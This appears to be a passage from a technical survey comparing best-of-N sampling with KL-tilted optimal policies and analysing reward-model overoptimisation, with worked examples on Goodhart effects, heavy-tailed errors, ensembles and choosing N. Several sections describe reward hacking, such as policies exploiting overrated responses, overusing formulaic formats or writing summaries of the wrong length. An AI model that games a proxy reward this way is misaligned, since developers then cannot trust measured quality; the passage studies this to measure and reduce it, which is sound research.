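This solution is much older than its use in alignment. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) traces the transformation to work by Miller, and *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015) derives the same chain from a control problem that penalizes divergence. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov found optimal policies of this exponential form for such control problems in 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered them.

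### A chain that tends to stay put

A chain with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and earns 1 for every step that ends in state two. The example and its numbers do not come from Balasundaram and Rameshwar's paper. The rows of G are (0.9, 0.1e^α) and (0.1, 0.9e^α), and the leading eigenvalue is

g(α) = ½ [ 0.9(1 + e^α) + √( 0.81(1 + e^α)² − 3.2e^α ) ].

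Under the reference model, the chain spends half its time in state two, so the average reward is 0.5 per step. With a budget of 0.01 nats per step, α is 0.101 and g is 1.064. The optimal chain stays in state two with probability 0.936, up from 0.9, and moves there from state one with probability 0.154, up from 0.1. It spends 71% of its time in state two, which raises the average reward by 0.207 per step.

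The probability of moving from state one to state two is 0.109 at the last step, when no later reward remains, and settles at 0.154 far from the end. The difference shrinks by about a fifth with each step back from the end, so only about the last twenty steps differ noticeably from 0.154.

The table compares this chain with a memoryless model that picks each state half the time.

| KL per token in nats | Gain per token, chain | Gain per token, independent | Ratio |
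|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.207 | 0.071 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.418 | 0.157 | 2.7 |
| 0.105 | 0.500 | 0.225 | 2.2 |

The factor of three at small budgets follows from the square-root law, in which the gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. In this chain, rewards k steps apart have a correlation of 0.8^k, so the variance of the total reward over a long response is approximately

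m × 0.25 × (1 + 2(0.8 + 0.64 + …)) = m × 0.25 × 9.

Correlation multiplies the variance by nine and the standard deviation by three. Moving the chain into state two adds 1 to the reward immediately and 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4 to the expected later reward, whereas with independent tokens it adds only the immediate 1.

The advantage shrinks at larger budgets because the chain reaches its maximum reward at a lower divergence than the memoryless model. Staying in state two forever has a divergence of −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats per step, while the memoryless model needs log 2, or 0.693 nats per token, to reach the same reward.

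Correlation can also reduce the gain. If the chain switches state with probability 0.9, a high reward usually precedes a low one, and the long-run variance is a ninth of its value for independent tokens. With a small budget, the gain in reward is then only a third as large.

Best-of-N with a fixed number of samples benefits in the same way. By the central limit theorem, best-of-16 adds about 59 to the total reward of a 500-step response from the first chain, and about 20 if the tokens are independent. The difference is larger when N grows with length. A gain of 0.418 per token over 100 tokens requires about exp(5), or 150, samples from the chain and about exp(41), or 6 × 10^17, from the memoryless model. These figures are correct only on an exponential scale, but they show that estimates based on independent tokens can greatly overstate the number of samples needed for a quality that persists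 through a text, such as a polite tone.

### Best-of-N on a Markov chain

When tokens are independent, the share of each token in a response determines the response's probability and reward. For a Markov chain, Balasundaram and Rameshwar instead use the share of each pair of adjacent states. A sequence enters and leaves each state equally often, give or take one, so in a long response the share of pairs that end in a given state nearly equals the share that start in it.

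The pair shares give the transition frequencies b in the response. A Markov version of Sanov's theorem gives their probability under the reference model as about exp(−m KL(b‖P)), where KL(b‖P) is the divergence between the observed and reference transitions, averaged over states in proportion to how often the response visits them. The reward per step is a weighted sum of the pair shares, so the probability of an atypical reward s per step falls as exp(−m D(s)), where D(s) is the smallest divergence among all balanced transition frequencies that give s. Balasundaram and Rameshwar point out that deriving the reward probabilities from the shares is also simpler than the method Yang and colleagues used for independent tokens.

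Let s* be the highest reward per step with D(s*) ≤ δ. As with independent tokens, the optimal chain at a budget of δ has a reward of s* per step, and the best of N = exp(mδ) draws almost certainly has a reward close to s* per step. Rewards above s* are too rare to appear among that many draws, while rewards just below it appear many times, because D is convex and so is below δ there.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for independent tokens, with log g in place of log Z. In the limit, the divergence of best-of-N from the optimal policy, divided by m, is at most δ − αs* + log g(α), which is zero.

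*Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* shows that a Markov chain conditioned on an atypical average behaves over long times like the tilted chain. This is another way to see why the two policies agree, since the highest-reward response among exp(mδ) draws is roughly a sample from the reference model conditioned on an exceptionally high reward.

The limitations of Yang and colleagues' Theorem 2 remain. In particular, it assumes a finite tilt strength α, so in the two-state example it applies only to budgets below 0.105 nats per step.

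### Exact equality for one-step outputs

Yang and colleagues also asked when the two policies are close for short outputs. Balasundaram and Rameshwar answer part of this question for single-step outputs. They treat the output as one object, so their argument also holds for a whole response, however its tokens depend on each other.

Suppose that no two draws ever have the same reward, and let F(r) be the share of the reference model's output that scores at most r. Best-of-N multiplies the reference density of a response with reward r by N F(r)^(N−1), whereas tilting multiplies it by exp(αr)/Z. If the policies are equal, these factors must agree at every reward. Taking the (N−1)th root shows that F must be an exponential function up to a maximum reward b:

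F(r) = exp( α(r − b)/(N−1) ) for r ≤ b,

and 1 above b. Conversely, every reward with this distribution makes the two policies identical. Good responses then crowd together just below the maximum, while bad ones trail off far below it.

A reward with this distribution is a rescaled log quantile, for which best-of-N was already known to be optimal. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived this equivalence in *BOND* and pointed out that the reward encourages a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek excellent ones, because the logarithm is steepest at low quantiles. Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed the converse, that when there are no ties, best-of-N is not optimal for any other reward distribution.

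They also conclude that exact equality is possible only for continuous outputs, but this does not follow. With finitely many responses, two draws can be the same response and so have the same reward, which means the theorem's assumption already excludes finite response sets. In the two-response example, the policies agree exactly at every N. Sessa and colleagues include a correction for discrete outcomes, which gives a matching reward for any finite ranking at a chosen N. In the three-outcome example, best-of-2 multiplies the probabilities of the bottom, middle and top outcomes by 0.3, 1.1 and 1.8. If the outcomes' rewards were the logs of these factors, the tilted policy with α = 1 would equal best-of-2. With three or more outcomes, though, rewards that match at one N generally do not match at another.

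### The gap for a finite vocabulary

If the log-quantile reward is used without the correction, a small gap remains. Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate it for a vocabulary of d equally likely words, where the word ranked i from the bottom has a reward that is a constant plus a multiple of log(i/d). The tilted policy chooses this word with probability proportional to i^(N−1), and best-of-N with probability proportional to i^N − (i−1)^N. For N of at least 4 and large d,

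KL(π_N‖τ) ≈ N / (8(N−2)d²).

With 100 words and 16 samples, the gap is about 0.000014 nats. Using ten times as many words makes it a hundred times smaller. The approximation requires d to be large compared with N. With ten words and N = 16, it gives 0.0014 nats, whereas the exact gap is about 0.0006. The paper's plot compares exact values for N = 10 with 1/(8d²), which omits the factor N/(N−2), equal to 1.25 in this case.

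The gap is small because the reward was chosen to match best-of-N. For other rewards, a larger vocabulary does not close the gap. The table gives the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy that is equally far from the reference model, in the limit of infinitely many outcomes. Only the first row comes from the papers.

| Reward under the reference model | N = 16, nats | N = 1,000, nats |
|---|---|---|
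| Log quantile | 0 | 0 |
| Quantile (win rate) | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Log of an exponential variable | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Exponential | 0.70 | 1.45 |

For the last three rewards, drawing more samples moves best-of-N further from the optimal policy.

### Yang and colleagues' random distributions

Yang and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict the table. They generated a random reference distribution and a random distribution q over the same outcomes, set the reward to log q, and compared best-of-N with the optimal policy. With more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the two was below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They call the first result "striking" and hope that later work will explain it.

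They do not state how they drew the random distributions, and the result depends heavily on this choice. A common shortcut is to draw K numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total. The reward of an outcome is then the log of a uniform number minus a constant, and that log has exactly the distribution that Balasundaram and Rameshwar's theorem requires. With enough outcomes, the policies would agree almost perfectly because of how the rewards were generated.

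Two other methods of drawing q would give gaps far above the reported 0.01. The first draws exponentially distributed numbers and divides them by their total, which makes every possible distribution q equally likely. The rewards are then logs of exponential variables, and the gap approaches 0.15 nats at N = 16 and 0.45 at N = 1,000. The second exponentiates Gaussian numbers and normalises them. The reward is then Gaussian, and the gap approaches 0.29 and 0.67 nats at the same two values of N.

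Normalised uniform draws are therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation. If N is about as large as the number of outcomes, best-of-N nearly always returns one of the top few. Their random rewards are irregularly spaced, which should leave a gap well above 0.01 nats. For the bound to hold at N = 1,000, there would probably have to be far more than 1,000 outcomes, or the distributions would have to be more regular than independent draws.

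The experiment is therefore weak evidence that best-of-N is close to optimal for short outputs in general. A more informative test would use the scores that a trained reward model gives to many responses to the same prompt, since the distribution of those scores determines the gap between best-of-N and the optimum.

### Longer memory and whole-text rewards

The Markov result applies to responses that are much longer than the chain's memory. Suppose the two-state chain stays in its current state with probability 0.999 instead of 0.9. In the long run, correlation multiplies the variance of its total reward by 999. But over 500 steps the factor is only about 370, and 61% of responses never leave their first state. At that length the chain behaves more like a choice between two outcomes than like a long sequence, and the eigenvalue formulas describe it poorly.

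Large language models are an extreme case. Balasundaram and Rameshwar count them as Markov chains because they predict from a limited context. But that context usually holds the entire response, so the first token can still affect the last, and the chain never returns to an earlier state. Even a context of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^14 states, and a response must visit states repeatedly before its pair shares give any information about the transition probabilities. A token that ends the response also breaks the assumptions, since no other state can follow it.

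Balasundaram and Rameshwar suggest extending the result to mixing processes, in which the influence of early tokens fades with distance. Much of their argument would probably carry over, because it mainly requires the log of the average of exp(α × reward) to grow in proportion to length, at a rate that varies smoothly with α. Nobody has yet shown that trained language models and their rewards satisfy this condition.

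The theory also does not cover rewards that score a text only as a whole. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that the additive model resembles process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. The additive model does not fit a grader who gives an essay a single mark. Adding a state for "already contains an error" would not extend the theorem to mathematical proofs, because a proof can never leave that state and the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other.

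When a single score rates the whole output, greater length does not by itself bring best-of-N closer to the optimum. The gap depends only on the distribution of the scores, so with Gaussian scores, the gap for best-of-16 is the same whether an essay has fifty tokens or five thousand.

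## When the reward is an imperfect proxy

So far, the reward that selects the responses has also been the measure of success. In practice, developers optimise a proxy reward U, which is the true reward V plus an error X. Tilting and best-of-N both change a response's probability only through its proxy score, so among responses with the same score they keep the reference model's proportions. The outcome therefore depends on one curve:

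m(u) = average true reward among the reference model's responses with proxy score u.

The expected true reward after alignment is the average of m(u) over the aligned model's proxy scores, where m(u) is the average true reward of responses with proxy score u. Tilting harder or drawing more samples always moves those scores up. So however inaccurate the proxy is, the expected true reward can fall only if m(u) decreases over some range of scores.

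### Gaussian errors

Suppose that V and X are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Then m is a straight line,

m(u) = μ_V + ρ²(u − μ_U), with ρ² = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²),

where μ_V and μ_U are the reference averages and ρ is the correlation between true reward and proxy. Gao and colleagues derive this line and call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. The optimal policy for the proxy gains σ_U √(2 KL) in proxy reward. Since σ_U = σ_V/ρ, its gain in true reward is

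ρ² σ_U √(2 KL) = ρ σ_V √(2 KL).

With σ_V = σ_X = 1, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.71. Optimising the proxy with a KL budget of 10 nats then raises it by 6.32 and the true reward by 3.16, whereas optimising the true reward directly would raise it by 4.47. Half of the proxy's gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising with √KL at every budget, so this model alone cannot produce a decline in true reward.

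Dependence between V and X does not change that as long as the two are jointly Gaussian. The true gain becomes

(Var V + Cov(V, X))/σ_U × √(2 KL),

which rises at every budget or falls from the first nat, depending on the sign of the bracket. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that the true reward grows without limit if Var V exceeds Var X, a condition that guarantees a positive bracket. They also show that among responses above an ever higher proxy threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward tends to zero. The remaining scores lie close together, while responses with equal scores still vary as much in quality as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the average quality keeps rising anyway.

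They add that a positive covariance lowers the true reward, but this holds only at a fixed proxy score. If Var V = 1 and Var X = 0.25, raising the covariance from 0 to 0.25 lowers the true reward per unit of proxy from 0.80 to 0.71 but increases the true gain at a given divergence by about 6%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−ax) with a > 0. The main theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected proxy reward above M and a divergence below ε.

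The construction takes a high threshold t, raises the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scales all other responses down. Those high scorers contribute at least c to the average, because each of them scores more than t. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ),

where P(U > t) is the reference probability. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases, while the gain does not.

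The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and a proxy that exceeds x with probability x^−3. Proxy reward increases by about 15 in every row. The last column uses the same construction with an exponential tail, where the gain is about 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL in nats, power-law tail | Largest possible change in true reward | KL in nats, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
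| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 10.0 |

The fourth column assumes a sub-Gaussian true reward with σ = 1, so the earlier ceiling limits its change to at most √(2 KL). In the bottom row, the proxy therefore rises by 15 while the true reward barely changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for any light-tailed true reward, without assuming anything about how error and true reward depend on each other.

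The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the normalising constant is infinite for every tilt strength, so the penalised problem has no best policy at any λ, and the outcome depends on the training algorithm. According to the paper, proxy reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might still rise. If developers cap the divergence instead, the paper predicts almost no true gain, because making rare exploits more extreme eventually raises the proxy reward more than improving ordinary responses does. A bounded proxy avoids the problem, but it may misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

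### Independent errors

The paper's reassuring results assume that V and X are independent. Because exp(αU) is the product of exp(αV) and exp(αX), tilting by the proxy then changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V would. The error only adds divergence. If the tilted policies exist, the true reward therefore never falls as the penalty weakens, whatever the distributions of V and X.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* goes further and states that the true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper bound. Its definition counts an exponential tail as light, but the claim fails for such a tail. Let V be standard Gaussian and X exponential with mean 1. The tilted policy exists only for α below 1, and the true gain equals α, so the gain stays below 1 at any budget. At 10 nats of divergence, the true reward has risen by 0.92 and the error by about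 12. The claim requires the error to have a tail lighter than any exponential, as a Gaussian does.

Selecting by a threshold gives a different result. If the error X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the true reward V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the paper proves that the average true reward among responses with proxy scores above t returns to the reference average as t grows. This happens because a very high proxy score almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality. Best-of-N is a mixture of such threshold rules, so under these conditions its average true reward first rises and then falls back to the reference average as N grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure helps, stops helping or does harm.

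Best-of-N can also decline temporarily when the error is bounded. Suppose V is standard Gaussian and the proxy overrates one response in a thousand by 20, regardless of its quality. This example does not come from any of the papers.

| N | KL in nats | True reward without errors | True reward with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
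| 3,000 | 7.01 | 3.54 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 1.50 |

Once N reaches the thousands, the draws usually include an overrated response, and best-of-N picks it even if it is mediocre. With 10,000 draws, about ten are overrated and best-of-N picks the best of them, so quality recovers. Tilting by the same proxy never lowers the true reward, but nearly all of its divergence comes from favoring the proxy's error. At a divergence of 6.6 nats, tilting raises the true reward by only 0.5.

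### Do reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for strings that Starling scores highly. The best string they found was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. So the exploit in the theorem does not look practical for these models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and a light-tailed proxy suggests, but does not prove, that the error is also light-tailed.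 Scores are bounded when length is limited, so no tail is strictly heavy, and the relevant question is whether the tail behaves like a heavy one over the scores that a policy can reach.

### Errors that depend on quality

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reward model trained on sensible answers may give its highest scores to something that no sensible answer resembles. Under tilting, the true reward changes at the rate

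d E_τ[V] / dα = Cov_τ(V, U),

the covariance of true reward and proxy under the current policy. A peak occurs where this covariance changes from positive to negative.

A model with three kinds of response is enough to show how a proxy reward can differ from the true reward. Plain responses have probability 0.6 and score 0 on both rewards. Good responses have probability 0.399 and score 1 on both. Exploits have probability 0.001 and score 3 on the proxy, but their true reward is 0.

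| λ | KL in nats | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward if the proxy had no error, same λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 2.98 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 5.80 | 2.75 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Good responses become less likely once the average proxy reward exceeds their score of 1, which happens at a divergence of about 0.63 nats. The true reward declines from then on.

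A proxy is not necessarily safe to optimise even if its errors average zero at every level of true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which the true reward V is standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling responses, since only they can have large errors. The paper gives the limit of the true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, the top of the middling range, so the true reward still stays bounded. A proxy is safe to optimise if, instead, responses with proxy score u have an average true reward of u, because then m(u) = u, which always rises.

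In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, the average true reward among samples whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m falls to its minimum as m grows. The true reward V is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when V is smaller. As m grows, the average approaches (η/m)^k, where η is the smallest possible error and k sets how fast the tail shrinks. A larger k means a lighter tail and makes the average fall faster, so they conclude that lighter tails do more harm.

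That comparison also depends on the units of the proxy. In their model, (η/m)^k is also approximately the probability of exceeding the threshold. For every k, keeping the top 1% of responses therefore gives an average true reward of about 0.01 and a divergence of log 100. Changing k changes the scale of the errors but hardly affects which responses are selected.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

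To measure the decline without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a synthetic judge and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the judge's score as optimisation increased.

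With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gain in the judge's score:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and α is not the tilt strength. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at N = 60,000. They expect the other formula to fail at zero, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β) and returns to zero at four times the divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

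Results for single prompts are more erratic than the averages. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which the judge scored at 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the judge scored at −0.34, and the highest out of 30,000 described a pothole, which the judge scored at 0.55.

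Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and judge to regressional error, which reduces α. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data. For example, it may have learned to favor longer answers because they were better in that data. In the toy models, this corresponds to an m(u) that starts to fall at high scores. Gaussian errors cannot produce the peak. Independent errors that are rare and large can produce it for best-of-N, but not for a policy that stays close to the tilted optimum, so they are a poor explanation for a decline that occurs under both methods. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also suggests that the errors are not independent, though it notes that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

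No toy model here yields the fitted formulas. A weak tilt comes closest, giving a true gain with one term proportional to √KL and another proportional to KL, as in the best-of-N formula. The second term is negative if the proxy scores are symmetric and m(u) bends downwards. However, this expansion holds only at small budgets, and the fit extends to 10 nats. The exact form may not matter much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, has a similar error.

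Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent Gaussian variables and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If each response suits a given prompt with probability q, about 2qM of them are relevant. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those, and

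true gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ KL, log(1 + 2qM) } ).

If 2qM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.7σ, and ten times as much data raises the limit to 4.3σ. Increasing the divergence beyond log(1 + 2qM) cannot raise this limit. The bound predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls. In the matching construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average.

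To test the rule, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter judge. Apart from a constant, the peak true reward grew roughly in proportion to √log M. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so those data cannot distinguish the two formulas. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M.

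### The loss at a given penalty

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy aligned to the proxy with one aligned to the true reward at the same λ. Since exp(U/λ) = exp(V/λ) exp(X/λ), the proxy-aligned policy is the ideal policy π* tilted a second time, by the error. The covariance identity then gives the loss in true reward:

loss = −Cov_π*( V, exp(X/λ) ) / E_π*[ exp(X/λ) ].

They write it in an equivalent form, as a covariance under the reference model. In the three-response example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 raises exp(X/λ) for an exploit from about 20 to about 160,000, and the loss from 0.007 to 0.86.

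They conclude that the impact of the proxy grows exponentially as λ falls, but in the formula the loss also depends on how the error varies with the true reward. An error independent of the true reward causes no loss at a fixed λ, whatever its size, but it increases the divergence. With σ_V = σ_X = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policies aligned to the true reward and to the proxy both gain 2 units of true reward, but their divergences are 2 and 4 nats. The loss can also be negative. For example, a proxy equal to twice the true reward has the error X = V, and tilting by it is the same as halving λ, which increases the gain in true reward.

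A second result bounds the size of the loss by

(W/λ) × (standard deviation of V) × (root-mean-square error),

where both averages are over the reference model's responses and W limits how many times more likely tilting can make any response. For rewards between −B and B, W is at most exp(2B/λ). With B = 1 and λ = 0.2 the factor W/λ can be as large as 110,000, so a proxy would have to be extremely accurate for the bound to guarantee anything.

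Low error on the training comparisons does not ensure this accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant to every helpful answer's score leaves the training loss unchanged, but it can make the policy answer when it should refuse. They argue that training data should record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In their example, comparing answers with refusals would also determine the constant.

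### Averaging several reward models

The bound suggests averaging the scores of several reward models. Suppose that n models are independent draws from the same training process, that their scores are bounded, and that the average score over all possible training runs equals the true reward for every response. The mean of the n scores then has a root-mean-square error √n times smaller than a single model's, so using five models would cut it to 45%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from using the proxy shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) at a fixed λ.

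Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models reduces the root-mean-square error to 77% of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 71%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already tested how much the errors differ. They pretrained five language models of each size from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected by best-of-N. Models from the same pretraining run as the selector rated those responses much higher than models from other runs did, and larger models did not close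 this gap. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore make errors that are far from independent.

Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than individual reward models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these patterns, so averaging their scores could not remove them.

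Another remedy Gao and colleagues consider is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds of optimisation. If the fitted constants stay the same and distances add up over rounds, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final true reward but leaves the regressional part of the gap unchanged. Fresh comparisons can also correct errors that a whole ensemble shares, if the judges notice them.

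## How many samples to draw from a flawed reward

When the proxy is flawed, drawing more samples in best-of-N raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding a bad one that the proxy overrates. The best N depends on how common each kind is and how far the proxy overrates the bad ones.

### Regret and coverage

Regret is the average true reward of a chosen comparison policy minus that of the method under study. The comparison policy π* can be any policy that does better than the reference model. How hard it is to match depends on coverage, the probability that the reference model already gives to the responses π* would produce. A common measure is the coefficient

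C = E_π*[ π*(y)/p(y) ],

the average factor by which π* raises the probability of its own responses. A small C means good coverage. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so KL(π*‖p) is at most log C.

Suppose the reference model gives a good response 5% of the time, and good responses score 0.8 on both the true reward and the proxy. Another 0.1% of the time, it gives a worthless response that the proxy scores at 1. All other responses score 0 on both. Let π* be the reference model conditioned on giving a good response. It makes each good response 20 times as likely, so C is 20 and the divergence is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

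Best-of-N returns a good response when the draws include at least one good response and no overrated one, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

| N | Chance of returning the overrated response | Proxy reward | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.328 | 0.318 | 0.482 |
| 77 | 7.4% | 0.801 | 0.726 | 0.074 |
| 300 | 25.9% | 0.852 | 0.593 | 0.207 |
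| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.926 | 0.294 | 0.506 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.795 |

Regret is lowest at N = 77. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop there.

### What a tuned N guarantees

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the regret for rewards between 0 and a maximum R. They measure the proxy's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error over the reference model's responses. In the example, ε² is 0.001, so ε is about 0.032.

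They first show that some regret is unavoidable. For any selection method and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a combination of true reward, proxy and comparison policy for which the method's regret is at least ¼√C·ε, however many samples it draws. This bound is 0.035 with the example's values. It applies to the worst case, so a method can do better on a particular pair of rewards.

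Best-of-N can lose reward by missing good responses or by selecting responses that the proxy overrates. The second loss is limited because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error over its outputs is at most Nε² and the average error is at most √N·ε. The average error comes close to this bound when the proxy's errors are large and confined to about one response in N. In the example, the bound at N = 1,000 is 1, and the actual average error is 0.63.

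The loss from missing good responses depends on which kind of coverage one assumes. If π* makes no response more than C_max times as likely, then, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R exp(−N/C_max) + √N·ε.

The best choice is then N ≈ C_max log(R/ε), and the regret is within a logarithmic factor of the unavoidable regret, √C_max·ε. In the example, where C and C_max are both 20, the formula gives N = 69 if the unspecified constant is 1, which is close to the true optimum of 77.

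However, C_max can be much larger than C. Suppose that 1% of the time π* gives a response that the reference model gives once in 100,000 times, and that it otherwise behaves like the reference model. Then C_max is 1,000 but C is only about 11. When only C is small, the first term of the bound becomes R·C·log(R/ε)/N, which shrinks much more slowly as N grows. The best N is then about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the guaranteed regret is about

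(R·C·ε²·log(R/ε))^(1/3).

Apart from the logarithm, this regret is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Developers would have to make the proxy's error about 32 times smaller to cut this regret to a tenth, but only 10 times smaller to do the same for the unavoidable regret. Huang and colleagues prove that a better analysis can't close this gap, because for every N there are cases with good average coverage in which best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

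The formulas also require C and ε for each prompt, and developers know neither. An N that is right for one prompt may be far too large for another.

### A pessimistic alternative

In best-of-N, one number sets both the amount of computation and how far to trust the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which they define as (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the policy itself. If β is the price of this divergence and U the proxy reward, the best policy is

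π(y) = p(y) · max(0, (U(y) − c)/β),

with the cut-off c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below c never appear, and above c the weight rises in a straight line with the proxy score, whereas tilting makes it rise exponentially. No response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely, however many samples the method draws.

To sample from this policy, the method scores one batch of N responses and uses them to estimate c. It then goes through a second batch and accepts each response with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It returns the first response it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

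Up to a constant, the regret is at most

√C·ε + βC + ε²/β.

The second term is the regret from too much caution, and the third is the regret from too little. Setting β = ε/√C balances them and brings the total to the order of √C·ε, which matches the unavoidable regret. This takes about R√C/ε samples, ignoring logarithms. The number grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues show that no method that only samples and scores responses can reach the minimum regret with many fewer than 1/ε samples.

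Once β is fixed, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level. The difficulty is now in tuning β instead of N. In the example, β = 0.041 gives a regret of 0.020 with unlimited samples, but with β below 0.0002 the policy always returns the overrated response.

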